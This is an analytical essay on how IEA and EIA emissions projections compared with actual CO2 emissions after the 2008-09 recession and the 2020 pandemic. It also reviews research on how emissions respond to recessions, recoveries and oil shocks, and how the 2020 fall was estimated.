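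Some of the reversal probably reflects better data on the recession. The EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2010* shows world energy use falling by 1.2% in 2008 and 2.2% in 2009, whereas its *International Energy Outlook 2011* shows world CO2 emissions rising by 2.2% and 0.3% in those years. A sudden shift to coal large enough to explain the difference isn't plausible.

Most of the EIA's downward revision was in rich countries. The 2008 edition projected that OECD emissions would reach 14.7 Gt in 2020, while the 2011 edition projected that they would not return to their 2008 level of about 13.5 Gt until after 2020. The OECD therefore accounted for at least 1.2 Gt of the 1.8 Gt difference between the two editions, even though it had gained members in the meantime. This is consistent with data for 2010, when developed countries' emissions had only partly recovered from their fall.

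The recession explains only part of the 2 Gt that the EIA cut from its forecast of 2030 emissions. Enerdata's *DOE EIA released its IEO 2009* (2009) reports that the EIA also projected that oil prices would recover with the economy and reach $130 a barrel by 2030, in 2007 dollars. High oil prices restrain demand even without a banking crisis.

### The European surplus of emission allowances

Outdated projections created a flaw in the EU's carbon market. The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations and factories to hand in one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the total number of allowances is the cap. Governments had set the caps for 2008–2012 before the crisis. Negotiators agreed the tighter cap for 2020 in December 2008, using economic projections that were already out of date.

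Emissions from the covered plants fell by more than a tenth in 2009, but the number of allowances stayed the same. The cap was 1.87 Gt a year from 2008 to 2011 and tapered to 1.69 Gt by 2020, 21% below 2005 emissions. In the IEA's Reference Scenario from autumn 2009, the covered sectors' own emissions in 2020 were only 13% below 2005 levels. Companies could still comply by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries and using allowances saved during the recession. The IEA expected the accumulated surplus to reach 0.5 Gt by 2013.

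The real surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances at the end of 2013, roughly four times as much. A second recession in the euro area and heavy use of foreign credits added to it.

If companies save their unused allowances, a temporary dip in emissions doesn't reduce cumulative emissions unless the authorities withdraw the surplus. For example, a steelmaker that emits 10 tonnes less than expected in 2009 can keep the 10 spare allowances, and it or a buyer can use them to emit 10 tonnes more in 2016. The EU only began moving allowances into a reserve in 2019.

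The recession also made the EU's 2020 target cheaper to meet, because the target stayed fixed while expected emissions fell. In May 2010 the European Commission lowered its estimate of the annual cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels from €70 billion to €48 billion. It estimated that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion a year, only €11 billion more than its original estimate for 20%.

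### How the projections compare with actual emissions

The year 2020 is a poor test of forecasts made in 2009, because they did not account for a pandemic. The years 2015 and 2019 are fairer tests, and 2011 shows the level of emissions just after the rebound.

According to later IEA statistics, fuel combustion emitted about 31.5 Gt of CO2 in 2011, 32.3 Gt in 2015 and 33.6 Gt in 2019. Scaling the IEA's 2007 figure by the growth in the Global Carbon Project's totals gives 31.5 Gt for 2011 and 33.9 Gt for 2019, so the choice of series makes little difference. The projected values for 2011 and 2019 are interpolations, and the 2009 edition's values for 2011 and 2015 are estimates based on the energy demand it projected.

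| GtCO2 | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 31.5 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| 2008 edition | 31.1 (−1%) | 34.0 (+5%) | 35.9 (+7%) |
| 2009 edition | about 29.5 (−6%) | 32 to 33 (about right) | 34.1 (+1%) |

By 2011, two years after the fall, world emissions were back on the path that the IEA had projected before the recession, and the revised path in the 2009 edition was about 2 Gt too low. The IEA had not foreseen the 2010 surge, and this error carried over into its projections for later years. The 2009 edition looks far more accurate when judged by emissions in 2019, but the 2011 figures suggest that the IEA was wrong to lower its path because of the crisis.

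The 2008 and 2009 editions both projected that emissions would grow by about 1.8% a year between 2011 and 2019, but actual growth was 0.8%. Over eight years, that difference added an overestimate of 7% to 8%. Nothing offset it in the 2008 edition. In the 2009 edition, it roughly cancelled the 6% underestimate left over from the crisis, so the projection for 2019 was close to actual emissions.

The EIA's editions show a similar pattern. The agency defines energy-related emissions slightly differently from the IEA, so the fairest comparison applies the growth in the IEA's statistics to the EIA's 2008 figure of 30.2 Gt, giving 33.2 Gt for 2015 and 34.5 Gt for 2019. Against these values, the 2008 edition's projections are 3% too high for 2015 and about 6% too high for 2019. The 2011 edition's projections are within about 1% for both years. The 2010 edition, which cut the projections most, is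 about 3% too low for 2019.

### China's slowdown and the rich countries' decline

China's slowdown is the usual explanation for the weak growth in global emissions in the 2010s. China's emissions rose fast until about 2013, stalled for three years as construction and heavy industry slowed, and then grew again at a slower pace. Comparing each region's emissions with the projections in the IEA's 2008 outlook shows how much of the forecast error China's slowdown explains.

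| Difference from the 2008 edition's path, GtCO2 | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about +1 | about 0 |
| OECD countries | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| World | +0.4 | −2.3 |

In 2011, global CO2 emissions were close to the earlier projection only because two large forecasting errors offset each other. OECD emissions had dropped to a lower level, and China had again grown faster than the IEA expected, even though the agency had admitted in 2008 that many projections, including its own, had "failed to anticipate the full magnitude" of China's boom.

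Global emissions went from 0.4 Gt above the IEA's pre-crisis path in 2011 to 2.3 Gt below it in 2019. China's slowdown accounts for about 1 Gt of this 2.7 Gt swing, and the continuing decline in the OECD for about 1.3 Gt. China emitted about 9.9 Gt in 2019, compared with 9.8 Gt on the IEA's path. This match somewhat overstates the projection's accuracy, because China later revised its coal statistics upwards. The revision raised emissions for the base year of 2006 by around 5%, so China's growth from that year was slower than projected.

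The crisis caused only part of the OECD shortfall. The 0.7 Gt gap in 2011 is a reasonable estimate of the recession's share, although high oil prices also contributed. The shortfall later grew by a further 1.3 Gt as American utilities replaced coal with cheap shale gas, Europe's economy stagnated and governments subsidised renewable power. By 2019, emissions from plants in the EU trading system were about 35% below their 2005 level, whereas the IEA had expected a 13% reduction by 2020.

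A Reference Scenario assumes no new policies, so failing to anticipate later subsidies is not a forecasting error, but misjudging costs is. In 2008 the IEA projected that solar plants would produce 111 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, and they produced about 700 in 2019. If the extra output replaced coal power, it avoided more than half a billion tonnes of CO2. But nuclear output was about 400 terawatt-hours lower than projected, which cancels much of that gain. The power mix therefore explains less of the total error than the well-known underestimates of solar power might suggest.

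### Published evaluations and the choice of test period

Burgess, Ritchie, Shapland and colleagues (2021), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, similarly tested the baselines that climate researchers use. They split emissions into the Kaya factors and compared projections with data for 2005–2017. Emissions grew less than projected, mostly because GDP per person grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed. Those years include the financial crisis and the weak recovery after it, so the finding fits the view that the recession did lasting damage to output, at least in rich countries. The finding doesn't directly apply to the IEA, which made different economic assumptions and whose projections the team used as a more realistic comparison.

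Scenarios look more accurate when they are judged over a longer period. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2021) compared emissions since 1990 with several generations of scenarios and found that emissions had stayed within the projected ranges. Emissions grew unusually fast in the 2000s and slowly in the 2010s, so the same scenario can look too low or too high if it is tested against only one of those decades. The IEA's two editions are an extreme case, since the one without the recession would have scored better in 2011 and the other would have scored better in 2019.

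## How emissions respond to recessions, recoveries and energy shocks

In 2009, the IEA and the EIA had to decide how much of the fall in emissions would last, with little research to guide them. Researchers have since measured how emissions respond when GDP shrinks and when it grows again. They usually express this response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in emissions that goes with a 1% change in GDP.

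If the elasticity of emissions with respect to GDP is the same when GDP falls as when it rises, a recovery that restores the lost GDP also restores the lost emissions. If it is larger when GDP falls, part of the drop in emissions lasts. If it is larger when GDP rises, each recession and recovery leaves emissions higher than before.

### How closely emissions follow GDP

*Evidence on business cycles and CO2 emissions* (Doda, 2014) uses the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a smoothing method, to split GDP and emissions in each of 122 countries into a slow trend and a short-term cycle. In most of them, emissions rise above their trend when GDP does, and they fluctuate more than GDP.

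Burke, Shahiduzzaman and Stern (2015), in *Carbon dioxide emissions in the short run*, studied 189 countries from 1961 to 2010 and found that a 1% rise in GDP goes with a rise of only about 0.5% in emissions in the same year. Emissions nevertheless swing more widely than GDP, so most of the swings have other causes. In a small country, for example, opening or closing one coal plant can noticeably change the national total. GDP growth and worldwide influences such as fuel prices together explain only 6% of the variation within countries, though a separate estimate for OECD members puts the figure at 38%.

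The response of emissions to growth also depends on which sectors are growing. Burke and colleagues estimate the elasticity of national emissions at 0.8 for growth in manufacturing, 0.5 for services and 0.2 for agriculture, though these estimates are imprecise. *Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2021) likewise reports a strong link between output and emissions in economies whose booms depend on energy-intensive sectors.

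### Two opposite findings

The best-known claim that emissions rise more with economic growth than they fall with decline comes from the sociologist Richard York. His *Asymmetric effects of economic growth and decline on CO2 emissions* (2012) compared GDP per person with emissions per person in more than 150 countries from 1960 to 2008. According to Yirka (2012), in *Environmentalist finds CO2 rises faster in good times than it falls in bad*, emissions rose 0.73% for each 1% of growth and fell only 0.43% for each 1% of decline. York argued that growth leaves behind cars, energy-hungry homes, factories and roads, which people keep using in a recession.

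Sheldon (2017), in *Asymmetric effects of the business cycle on carbon dioxide emissions*, found the reverse in quarterly US data. Emissions rose 0.2% for each 1% of growth and fell 1.8% for each 1% of decline. She attributed part of the difference to lower energy use per unit of industrial output during downturns.

Suppose GDP falls 5% and then returns to its old level, with no other trend in emissions. York's elasticities imply that emissions would end up 1.6% higher than before the recession, while Sheldon's imply that they would end up 8% lower.

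York suggested in Live Science's *Economic Decline Not Enough to Reduce Planet-Warming Emissions* that his result might help explain why emissions fell less than expected in the financial crisis. But emissions in developed countries fell about twice as much as their GDP in 2009, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

### Sample, method and time scale

York estimated one average across many countries, giving Belgium the same weight as China, while Sheldon estimated the response of a single large emitter. Doda (2013), in *Emissions-GDP Relationship in Times of Growth and Decline*, showed how much this difference matters by estimating separate elasticities for 110 countries, using annual data from 1950 to 2011. Emissions responded more strongly to decline in 37 countries and more strongly to growth in 40. He could not detect a difference in the other 33.

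Emissions in the United States responded more strongly to economic decline than to growth, as in Sheldon's study, even though Doda used annual data. So the choice of country can produce the disagreement without any difference in time scale. Nine of the twenty largest emitters, including the United States, China and Russia, responded more strongly to decline, and these nine produced 57% of world emissions in 2009. Only three of the twenty, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, responded more strongly to growth.

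Many of these national results are based on very few recessions. Doda's data included eight years of falling GDP for the United States and five for China. China's official GDP did not fall in any year between 1977 and 2011, so the Chinese result probably reflects the political upheavals of the 1960s and 1970s, which are a poor guide to a modern Chinese recession.

York's average also depends on his statistical choices. Doda reproduced it with his own data, but the difference between growth and decline was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for emissions being much more erratic in some countries than in others. The difference almost vanished when he also allowed for each country's own trend and for global influences in each year. Burke and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion, with elasticities of 0.54 for years of growth and 0.51 for years of decline. They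 could reproduce York's significant gap only by ignoring how much this variability differs between countries and excluding countries with fewer than half a million people.

They did find York's pattern over longer periods, with emissions responding more to GDP growth than to decline. Over five-year intervals, the elasticity was 0.70 when GDP grew and 0.44 when it shrank, and the gap was wider over four-year intervals. But over three-year intervals the elasticity was slightly higher when GDP shrank, and GDP fell in only about a tenth of the longer intervals, so these results are weak evidence for a general rule.

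A background trend in emissions can also make the response to GDP look asymmetric when it isn't. Suppose a country's emissions would fall 1% a year with no economic growth, and their elasticity to GDP is 0.8 in both directions. If GDP grows 3%, emissions rise 1.4%, but if GDP shrinks 3%, emissions fall 3.4%. Dividing the change in emissions by the change in GDP suggests a strong asymmetry, although the elasticity is the same in both cases. This mistake is easier to make now that emissions are declining steadily in many rich countries.

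### Oil shocks behind the American result

Jiang and Stern (2023), in *Asymmetric business cycle changes in US carbon emissions and oil market shocks*, extended the US evidence to the pandemic. They used monthly data from January 1973 to December 2020 and corrected for the weather. Over the whole period, emissions changed by 0.6% for each 1% change in GDP during expansions and by 1.8% during recessions. When 2020 was excluded, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

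They then estimated each recession separately. The elasticities below add their estimate for each recession's difference to the figure for expansions, 0.6.

| US recession | Oil market shock | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | Supply | 2.3 |
| 1980 | Supply | 1.6 |
| 1981–82 | None | 0.0 |
| 1990–91 | Supply | 2.6 |
| 2001 | None | −0.7 (very imprecise) |
| 2008–09 | None | 0.7 |
| 2020 | Demand | 2.0 |

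Emissions fell unusually fast only in the four recessions that came with an oil shock. When Jiang and Stern added oil consumption to the model, the asymmetry disappeared or weakened in all four. Adding coal consumption did not reduce it. Transport and industry, the main users of oil, were also the only sectors with a significant asymmetry. This is good evidence that Sheldon's result reflects the kind of recessions the United States happened to have.

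The figure for 2008–09 looks low, since US emissions fell about 7% in 2009 while GDP fell less than 3%. The table counts only changes in emissions in the same month as the change in GDP, so it misses slower responses and power companies' switch from coal to cheaper gas. Classifying recessions by cause also takes some judgement. Jiang and Stern class 2008–09 as a financial recession but note that the economist James Hamilton blamed it partly on the oil price spike.

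A large fall in emissions may be mostly temporary. When Jiang and Stern included the four months after each change in GDP, the elasticities became 1.0 for expansions and 1.4 for recessions, and the difference was no longer significant. With these elasticities, a 5% fall in GDP followed by a full recovery would leave emissions about 2% below their old level, instead of the 8% that Sheldon's figures imply.

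### Effects that arrive late

GDP also affects emissions in later years. Burke and colleagues found that the elasticity rises from 0.5 in the first year to 0.8 after five years. A coal plant ordered during a boom may start operating years later, and a car bought in December adds little to that year's emissions. A recession lowers emissions in later years because companies and households buy less equipment, and during the recovery they can use idle equipment before they need more.

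In the year after a recession, emissions typically grow 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points more slowly than that year's GDP growth would suggest. This delayed effect is clearest in road transport, where energy use grows 2.5 points more slowly. Burke and colleagues found no delayed effect in industry.

After allowing for GDP, Burke and colleagues found that worldwide influences pushed emissions up more in 2010 than in any year since the 1980s. This was even more unusual because a typical recovery would have held emissions growth down. They suggest that the revival of trade and manufacturing contributed, because emissions respond strongly to both.

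### The falls of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s

Climate researchers often say that energy shocks cause lasting dips in emissions, while ordinary recessions cause only temporary ones. Peters and colleagues drew a similar contrast between the 1970s and 2009. The annual series from Friedlingstein and colleagues allows a rough test of this claim.

In the table below, the shortfall is the gap between actual emissions and the level they would have reached if they had kept growing at the average rate of the five years before the peak.

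| Peak | Low point | Fall | Passed old peak | Shortfall 3 years after peak | Shortfall 5 years after peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1975 | 0.5% | 1976 | 12% | 16% |
| 1979 | 1982 | 4.0% | 1985 | 12% | 13% |
| 1991 | 1992 | 3.0% | 1995 | 8% | 8% |
| 2008 | 2009 | 1.7% | 2010 | 2% | 5% |

Using the ten years before each peak changes the five-year shortfalls to 14%, 16%, 6% and 4%. The shortfalls for the two oil crises are still much larger than those for the later falls.

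The first oil crisis shows that the depth of a fall in emissions is a poor guide to its lasting effect. Emissions dropped by only half a percent and passed their old peak within three years, yet they ended up furthest below their earlier path. Growth slowed from 5.8% a year in the five years before 1973 to 3.5% a year between 1975 and 1979, even though those were recovery years. This was a trend change, one of the three readings of a fall.

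Slower economic growth after 1973 explains part of the slowdown in emissions growth. Burke and colleagues found that, after allowing for GDP, worldwide influences on emissions growth were large and positive in the late 1960s and early 1970s and generally smaller after the oil shock. Expensive oil is the obvious candidate to explain that change.

After 1979 the pattern was closer to a level shift. Emissions grew 2.8% a year in the five years before the peak and 2.4% a year from 1982 to 1991, but from a much lower starting point. Oil was not the only cause of the decline. The largest annual drop, 2.7%, came in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation and oil prices had already begun to fall. The data can't separate the delayed effects of expensive oil from those of the recession.

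The drop in emissions in 1992 looks larger than it was because the 1991 total includes roughly 0.13 billion tonnes of carbon from Kuwaiti oil wells that retreating Iraqi troops had set on fire. Excluding those fires, emissions fell about 0.9% in 1992 and passed their previous peak in 1993, and the five-year shortfall is about 4% rather than 8%.

Much of the rest reflects the economic collapse of the former Soviet Union and its neighbours. Russian emissions are still well below their 1990 level, so a lasting fall doesn't require an oil shock.

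By 2011, world emissions were within 2% of their pre-crisis path, so the dip after 2008 was mostly temporary globally, though not in developed countries.

Two episodes give reasonable support to the claim that energy shocks have lasting effects on emissions. The evidence that ordinary recessions don't have lasting effects comes largely from 2009, which Peters and colleagues themselves regarded as an exception. Burke and colleagues summarise them as arguing that earlier global slowdowns typically left emissions on a lower trend line.

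### Why some falls reverse and others last

A recession leaves equipment idle but doesn't remove it. A steelworks that shuts down one of its three furnaces can restart it when orders return, and a family that cancels a holiday still owns its car. Low fuel prices speed up the recovery.

When energy prices stay high for years, people and companies replace their equipment with kinds that use less of the expensive fuel. After the 1970s, drivers bought more efficient cars, and power companies replaced oil-fired plants with nuclear ones. Nobody reversed those investments when oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s.

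But using less oil does not always reduce CO2 emissions proportionally, because a utility that switches from oil to coal emits more CO2 per unit of electricity. In Jiang and Stern's data, US emissions from oil fell 3.5% for each 1% fall in GDP during recessions, while emissions from coal hardly changed.

If a steelworks closes permanently and its customers use less steel, emissions stay lower even without better technology. If another country makes the steel instead, national emissions fall but global emissions may not. The closure of some inefficient factories may also explain why oil use did not account for all of the industrial asymmetry in Jiang and Stern's study.

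The pandemic reduced oil use as sharply as a supply crisis, but it lowered oil prices instead of raising them. A supply crisis makes oil expensive, which gives people a reason to replace the equipment that burns it. In 2020 oil use fell because people travelled less, and low prices removed that reason. Jiang and Stern therefore attributed the fall to reduced transport rather than a shift to a greener economy.

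### What the cause of a fall tells a forecaster

Forecasting emissions after an ordinary recession starts with estimating how much of the lost GDP will return. The average elasticities from Burke and colleagues imply that a permanent 3% loss of GDP lowers emissions by about 1.5% in the first year and 2.4% after five years. If GDP returns to its old path, emissions should too. The elasticities are averages across countries, so the effect on world emissions also depends on which economies are shrinking.

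An oil supply shock justifies forecasting a deeper fall in emissions in the first year, but not necessarily a lasting one. Oil prices stayed high for about a decade after 1973, long enough for people to replace cars, boilers and power stations, whereas the 1990 spike ended within months. For the 2026 oil shock, too, how long prices stay high matters more than the size of the first dip. The better starting assumption is a temporary dip for a demand shock such as a lockdown, and a lasting drop to a lower level for an industrial collapse like the Soviet one.

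Researchers disagree about how much the asymmetry between emissions' responses to GDP growth and decline matters over decades. Doda simulated three five-year cycles of GDP, each with four years of 3% growth followed by a 5% fall in the fifth. GDP ended 22% higher. Emissions fell 5% in a typical country where they respond more to decline, and rose 26% in a typical country where they respond more to growth.

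Sheldon argued that long-run forecasts overstate US emissions because they are based on steady growth without recessions. Jiang and Stern expect the effect to be small unless there are major oil shocks, and to shrink as vehicles switch to electricity. Their view seems more plausible because they don't assume that every future recession will resemble the oil crises.

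## The 2020 fall and the recovery by 2022

Researchers had detailed estimates of the 2020 fall in emissions within weeks, whereas in 2009 they could not measure the fall until the year was over. Fuel statistics were still slow, so two teams used daily evidence such as lockdown rules, electricity output and road traffic. Both captured the spring collapse well. The full-year estimates were less accurate, and the early ones again overstated the fall. Estimates in late 2020 usually put it at 7%, but current data put it at 5.2%.

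### Estimating emissions from lockdown rules

Le Quéré, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporary reduction in daily global CO2 emissions during the COVID-19 forced confinement*, started from what governments had forbidden. They gave each of 69 countries, 50 US states and 30 Chinese provinces a daily score on a "confinement index":

- Level 0: no restrictions.
- Level 1: rules for small groups likely to carry the infection, such as quarantine for travellers.
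- Level 2: rules that stop normal life for a whole city or region, or for about half the population, such as closing schools and non-essential businesses.
- Level 3: a national lockdown for everyone except key workers.

They then estimated how much each level changed activity in six sectors. They used traffic and flight data for transport, and electricity demand in Europe, India and the United States for power. The evidence for other sectors was thinner. Industry figures came mainly from coal use at six Chinese companies and US steel output, and household figures came from British smart meters.

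| Sector | Share of world CO2 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Effect of level 3 on total CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 44.3% | 0% | −5% | −15% | −6.6% |
| Industry | 22.4% | −10% | −15% | −35% | −7.8% |
| Surface transport | 20.6% | −10% | −40% | −50% | −10.3% |
| Homes | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | +5% | +0.3% |
| Public buildings and commerce | 4.2% | −5% | −22.5% | −32.5% | −1.4% |
| Aviation | 2.8% | −20% | −75% | −75% | −2.1% |

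One formula combines these numbers for each place, sector and day:

Change in CO2 = normal daily CO2 × the sector's share × the change in activity at that day's level

Suppose a country normally emits 1 million tonnes a day, 20% of it from surface transport. Under level 3, transport emissions change by 1 × 0.20 × −0.50, a fall of 0.1 million tonnes a day. Adding up the changes across all sectors and places gives the change in world emissions. The last column of the table adds up the sectors for an economy with the world's average mix, which would emit about 28% less under a full lockdown.

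Global emissions were lowest on 7 April 2020, at 17% below the 2019 daily average, with a range of 11% to 25%. Surface transport accounted for 43% of that drop. The global fall never reached 28% because countries locked down at different times, and China had already relaxed its lockdown by 7 April. On each country's worst day, emissions fell by an average of 26%. Even on 7 April, the world emitted about as much as on an average day in 2006.

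The method assumes that a level 3 lockdown has the same effect on factories in Germany as in India, and that emissions change in proportion to activity. These are strong assumptions, but the method does isolate the effect of the restrictions, since it leaves out the weather and any trend already under way.

Le Quéré and colleagues did not know how long the restrictions would last, so they calculated three cases for the full year. Annual emissions would fall 4.2% if activity returned to normal by mid-June, or 5.3% if that took until the end of July. They would fall 7.5% if level 1 restrictions then stayed in place everywhere until December. The paper's headline range was 4% to 7%.

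The simple calculation that had gone wrong in 2009 was repeated for 2020 as a check. The International Monetary Fund expected world GDP to shrink by 3%, and CO2 emissions per unit of GDP had been falling by 2.7% a year, so the calculation gave a 5.7% fall in emissions. That is within half a percentage point of the current figure for 2020.

### Tracking activity directly

In *Near-real-time monitoring of global CO2 emissions*, Liu, Ciais and colleagues (2020) tracked activity directly instead of relying on lockdown rules. Their project, Carbon Monitor, takes each country's 2019 emissions by sector and scales them by the change in activity since the same date a year earlier. It uses hourly or daily electricity data from 31 countries, traffic data from 416 cities, records of individual flights, monthly industrial output in 62 countries and temperatures in 206.

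Converting such data into tonnes of CO2 also requires assumptions. The traffic data came from TomTom, a navigation company that reports how much longer a trip takes than it would on a clear road. A road with no congestion still has cars on it, so the team fitted a curve linking TomTom's congestion figures to car counts on main roads in Paris, then applied that curve to every other city. For heating, they assumed that fuel use in buildings depends only on the weather, because French gas data showed no extra effect from people staying at home.

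Carbon Monitor estimated that emissions were 8.8% lower in the first half of 2020 than in the first half of 2019, a drop of 1,551 million tonnes. Ground transport accounted for 40% of the drop, power for 22%, industry for 17%, aviation for 13%, and shipping and buildings for the rest.

Carbon Monitor's estimate of the fall in global emissions for April was 16.9%, very close to the 17% that Le Quéré and colleagues found for their lowest day. The match is reassuring, but the two methods are not fully independent, since both used TomTom's traffic data. The estimates differ more for individual sectors. Le Quéré and colleagues estimated that industrial emissions were 19% lower on 7 April, while Carbon Monitor's later estimate for the whole of April was a 9.9% fall. Different definitions of industry may explain part of that gap.

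Carbon Monitor compares 2020 with 2019, so its figures include every change in emissions, whatever the cause. The winter of early 2020 was unusually warm across much of the northern hemisphere. In January, before the pandemic had closed anything in the US, the EU or the UK, emissions were 9.5% lower than a year earlier in the US and 8.7% lower in the EU and the UK. Liu and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 accounted for 85% of the drop in power-sector emissions from January to March, and warm weather for the other 15%.

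### How 7% became 5.2%

In December 2020, the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2020* put the annual fall at about 7%, the median of estimates from four studies (6%, 7%, 7% and 13%). Using the median limited the influence of the 13% estimate (the mean would have been 8%), but all four estimates were too high.

There were signs of this at the time. The Norwegian climate institute CICERO (2020) noted that month that, by some estimates, daily emissions were almost back to their late-2019 level. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Global Daily CO2 emissions for the year 2020*, then extended the Carbon Monitor data to the end of December and found a fall of only 5.4%, or 1,901 million tonnes. They contrasted this with preliminary estimates of more than 8%, which had not covered the whole year.

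Subtracting the first-half fall from the full-year fall leaves only about 350 million tonnes for July to December, a drop of roughly 2%. The actual second-half fall was probably somewhat larger, because the update also reduced some of the estimated falls for spring. Emissions from power and industry had returned to their 2019 levels by August, and global emissions in December were 0.9% higher than a year before.

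New lockdowns in the autumn cut emissions much less than the first ones had. British emissions were 28.8% below their 2019 level in April but only 13.9% below it in November. In France the figures were 41.0% and 15.6%. French rules were looser the second time, and road traffic in Germany barely responded. A model that uses spring data to estimate a fixed effect for each level of restriction would overstate the effect of the autumn lockdowns.

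China was the larger problem. The next table sets the lowest and highest cases from Le Quéré and colleagues beside Carbon Monitor's full-year results.

| Change in 2020 | Lowest case | Highest case | Carbon Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2.6% | −5.6% | +0.5% |
| United States | −6.7% | −11% | −9.4% |
| EU and UK | −5.1% | −8.5% | −7.5% |
| India | −5.2% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
| World | −4.2% | −7.5% | −5.4% |

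In the United States, Europe and India, the declines were in the upper half of the projected range, consistent with restrictions lasting all year. China's emissions fell 10.6% in the first quarter but then averaged 3.9% above the same months of 2019, as factories and power stations made up for lost output. China emits over 10 Gt a year, so the 6-point difference between its result and the highest case equals about 0.6 Gt, which is most of the 0.8 Gt by which that case overestimated the global decline.

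The middle case, a fall of 5.3% (1.92 Gt), almost exactly matches today's figures of 5.2% (1.93 Gt). This was partly luck, because the case assumed normal activity from August onwards and no underlying growth in China, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

The estimated fall in 2020 has hardly changed since 2021. In November 2021, *Global fossil carbon emissions rebound near pre-COVID-19 levels* (Jackson, Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2021) put it at 5.4%, and the current data give 5.2%. The difference may not be a real revision, because the paper's rounded totals also imply about 5.2%, and correcting the current data for the leap day gives 5.5%.

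| GtCO2 | 2019 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Carbon Project, late 2020 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 2.4 |
| Jackson and colleagues, November 2021 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 1.9 |
| Friedlingstein and colleagues, May 2026 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 1.9 |

The first revision reduced the estimated 2020 fall by 0.5 Gt, nearly as much as emissions fell in 2009. Later revisions raised the 2019 and 2020 figures by about the same amount, which left the fall unchanged. If the 2026 budget's upward revision added the same amount to both years, the percentage fall would change by less than 0.1 percentage points.

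### Transport instead of heavy industry

Much of the 2020 decline came from reduced travel, whereas the 2009 decline was concentrated in the factories and power stations of rich countries. Liu and colleagues found that emissions from ground transport fell 10.9% over the full year, accounting for 37% of the global decline. Power-sector emissions fell 2.5% and industrial emissions only 1.4%. *Emissions rebound from the COVID-19 pandemic* (Davis, Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2022), a later Carbon Monitor analysis, reports that emissions from international flights fell 56%.

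Jackson and colleagues report that oil consumption fell 9.6% in 2020, compared with 4% for coal and 2.1% for gas. Output from wind, solar and other renewables rose 10% even as total energy demand fell.

The fall was also more widespread than in 2009, when India's emissions grew by 6%. The United States had the largest national drop, at 477 million tonnes, followed by India at 198 million. Emissions in the EU and the UK fell by a combined 231 million tonnes. Even with the declines in Japan and Russia included, and the small increase in China subtracted, these drops add up to only half of the global decline. The other half came from smaller economies and from international flights and shipping.

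### Why the fall barely shows in the atmosphere

The 2020 fall was twice as large as the previous single-year record, a drop of about 0.9 Gt in 1945. It still made almost no visible difference to the amount of CO2 in the air.

One part per million (ppm) of CO2 in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 Gt, so a 1.93 Gt fall in emissions equals about 0.25 ppm. Land and oceans absorb roughly half of what people emit, so the difference in the atmosphere is closer to 0.12 ppm, compared with an average concentration of about 410 ppm in 2019.

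The atmospheric CO2 concentration also kept rising, because people were still emitting 95% as much as the year before. In the data from Friedlingstein and colleagues, it rose by 2.5 ppm in 2019 and 2.3 ppm in 2020. The 0.2 ppm difference could easily be natural rather than an effect of the pandemic. During the 2010s, the annual rise changed by nearly 0.5 ppm on average from one year to the next, mainly because of the same swings in land uptake that had hidden the 2009 fall.

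Tohjima, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of fossil-fuel CO2 plummet in China due to COVID-19*, likewise note that nobody had detected a signal in the global growth rate. They did find one closer to the source, on Hateruma, a small Japanese island that lies downwind of China in winter and spring. They compared short-term swings in CO2 there with swings in methane. Because winds carry and dilute both gases together, the ratio between them is a better indicator of emissions than either gas alone. The ratio had risen along with China's emissions from 1997 to 2019, then dropped sharply in early 2020.

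Satellites also detected regional changes, as *Regional impacts of COVID-19 on carbon dioxide detected worldwide from space* describes. Such measurements are good evidence that the lockdowns cut emissions in particular places, but they are not yet precise enough to distinguish a global fall of 5% from one of 7%, so the revisions of the annual figure had to come from energy data.

### What came back in 2021

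In November 2021, Jackson and colleagues projected that emissions would grow 4.9% that year, with a range of 4.1% to 5.7%. In early 2022, with more months of data, they lowered the estimate to 4.2%. Current data show growth of 4.9%, the same as the first projection.

The Global Carbon Project's projection for 2021 was much more accurate than its projection for 2010, which had assumed that CO2 per unit of GDP would improve at its usual rate. For 2021 the team had seven to nine months of energy data for China, the United States, the EU and India, and needed GDP only for the rest of the world.

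Emissions from power and industry recovered before those from transport. Davis and colleagues estimated that power-sector emissions in 2021 were 1.5% higher than in 2019 and industrial emissions only 0.2% lower, while emissions from road transport and aviation remained well below 2019 levels. Coal and gas emissions passed their 2019 levels, but oil emissions did not. The IEA's *Global Energy Review* estimated that a full return to pre-pandemic travel would have added 0.6 Gt of CO2 in 2021. International aviation emissions were still only 60% of their pre-pandemic level.

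Electricity generation shows why so much of the fall was temporary. Suppose a grid produces 100 units of power, 40 from wind, solar, hydro and nuclear plants and 60 from fossil fuels. If demand drops by 10 units, operators usually cut back the fossil plants because their fuel costs more, so fossil output falls to 50 and emissions drop by about 17%. The grid looks much cleaner, but the idle plants can still run, so emissions rise again when demand returns.

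Davis and colleagues found this pattern in the large economies they examined. CO2 per unit of electricity fell steeply in the second quarter of 2020 and rose again as demand recovered. Coal plants had been idled rather than closed, so forecasters would have been wrong to read the fall as a sign of a faster shift to clean power.

The IEA reports that world electricity use rebounded in 2021, growing by almost 1,400 terawatt-hours, the largest increase on record. Renewable output rose by a record 500 terawatt-hours and nuclear output by 100, so fossil fuels supplied more than half of the increase. Gas prices then spiked, and power companies in Europe and the United States burned more coal instead. The IEA estimates that this switch alone added about 0.25 Gt of CO2 emissions.

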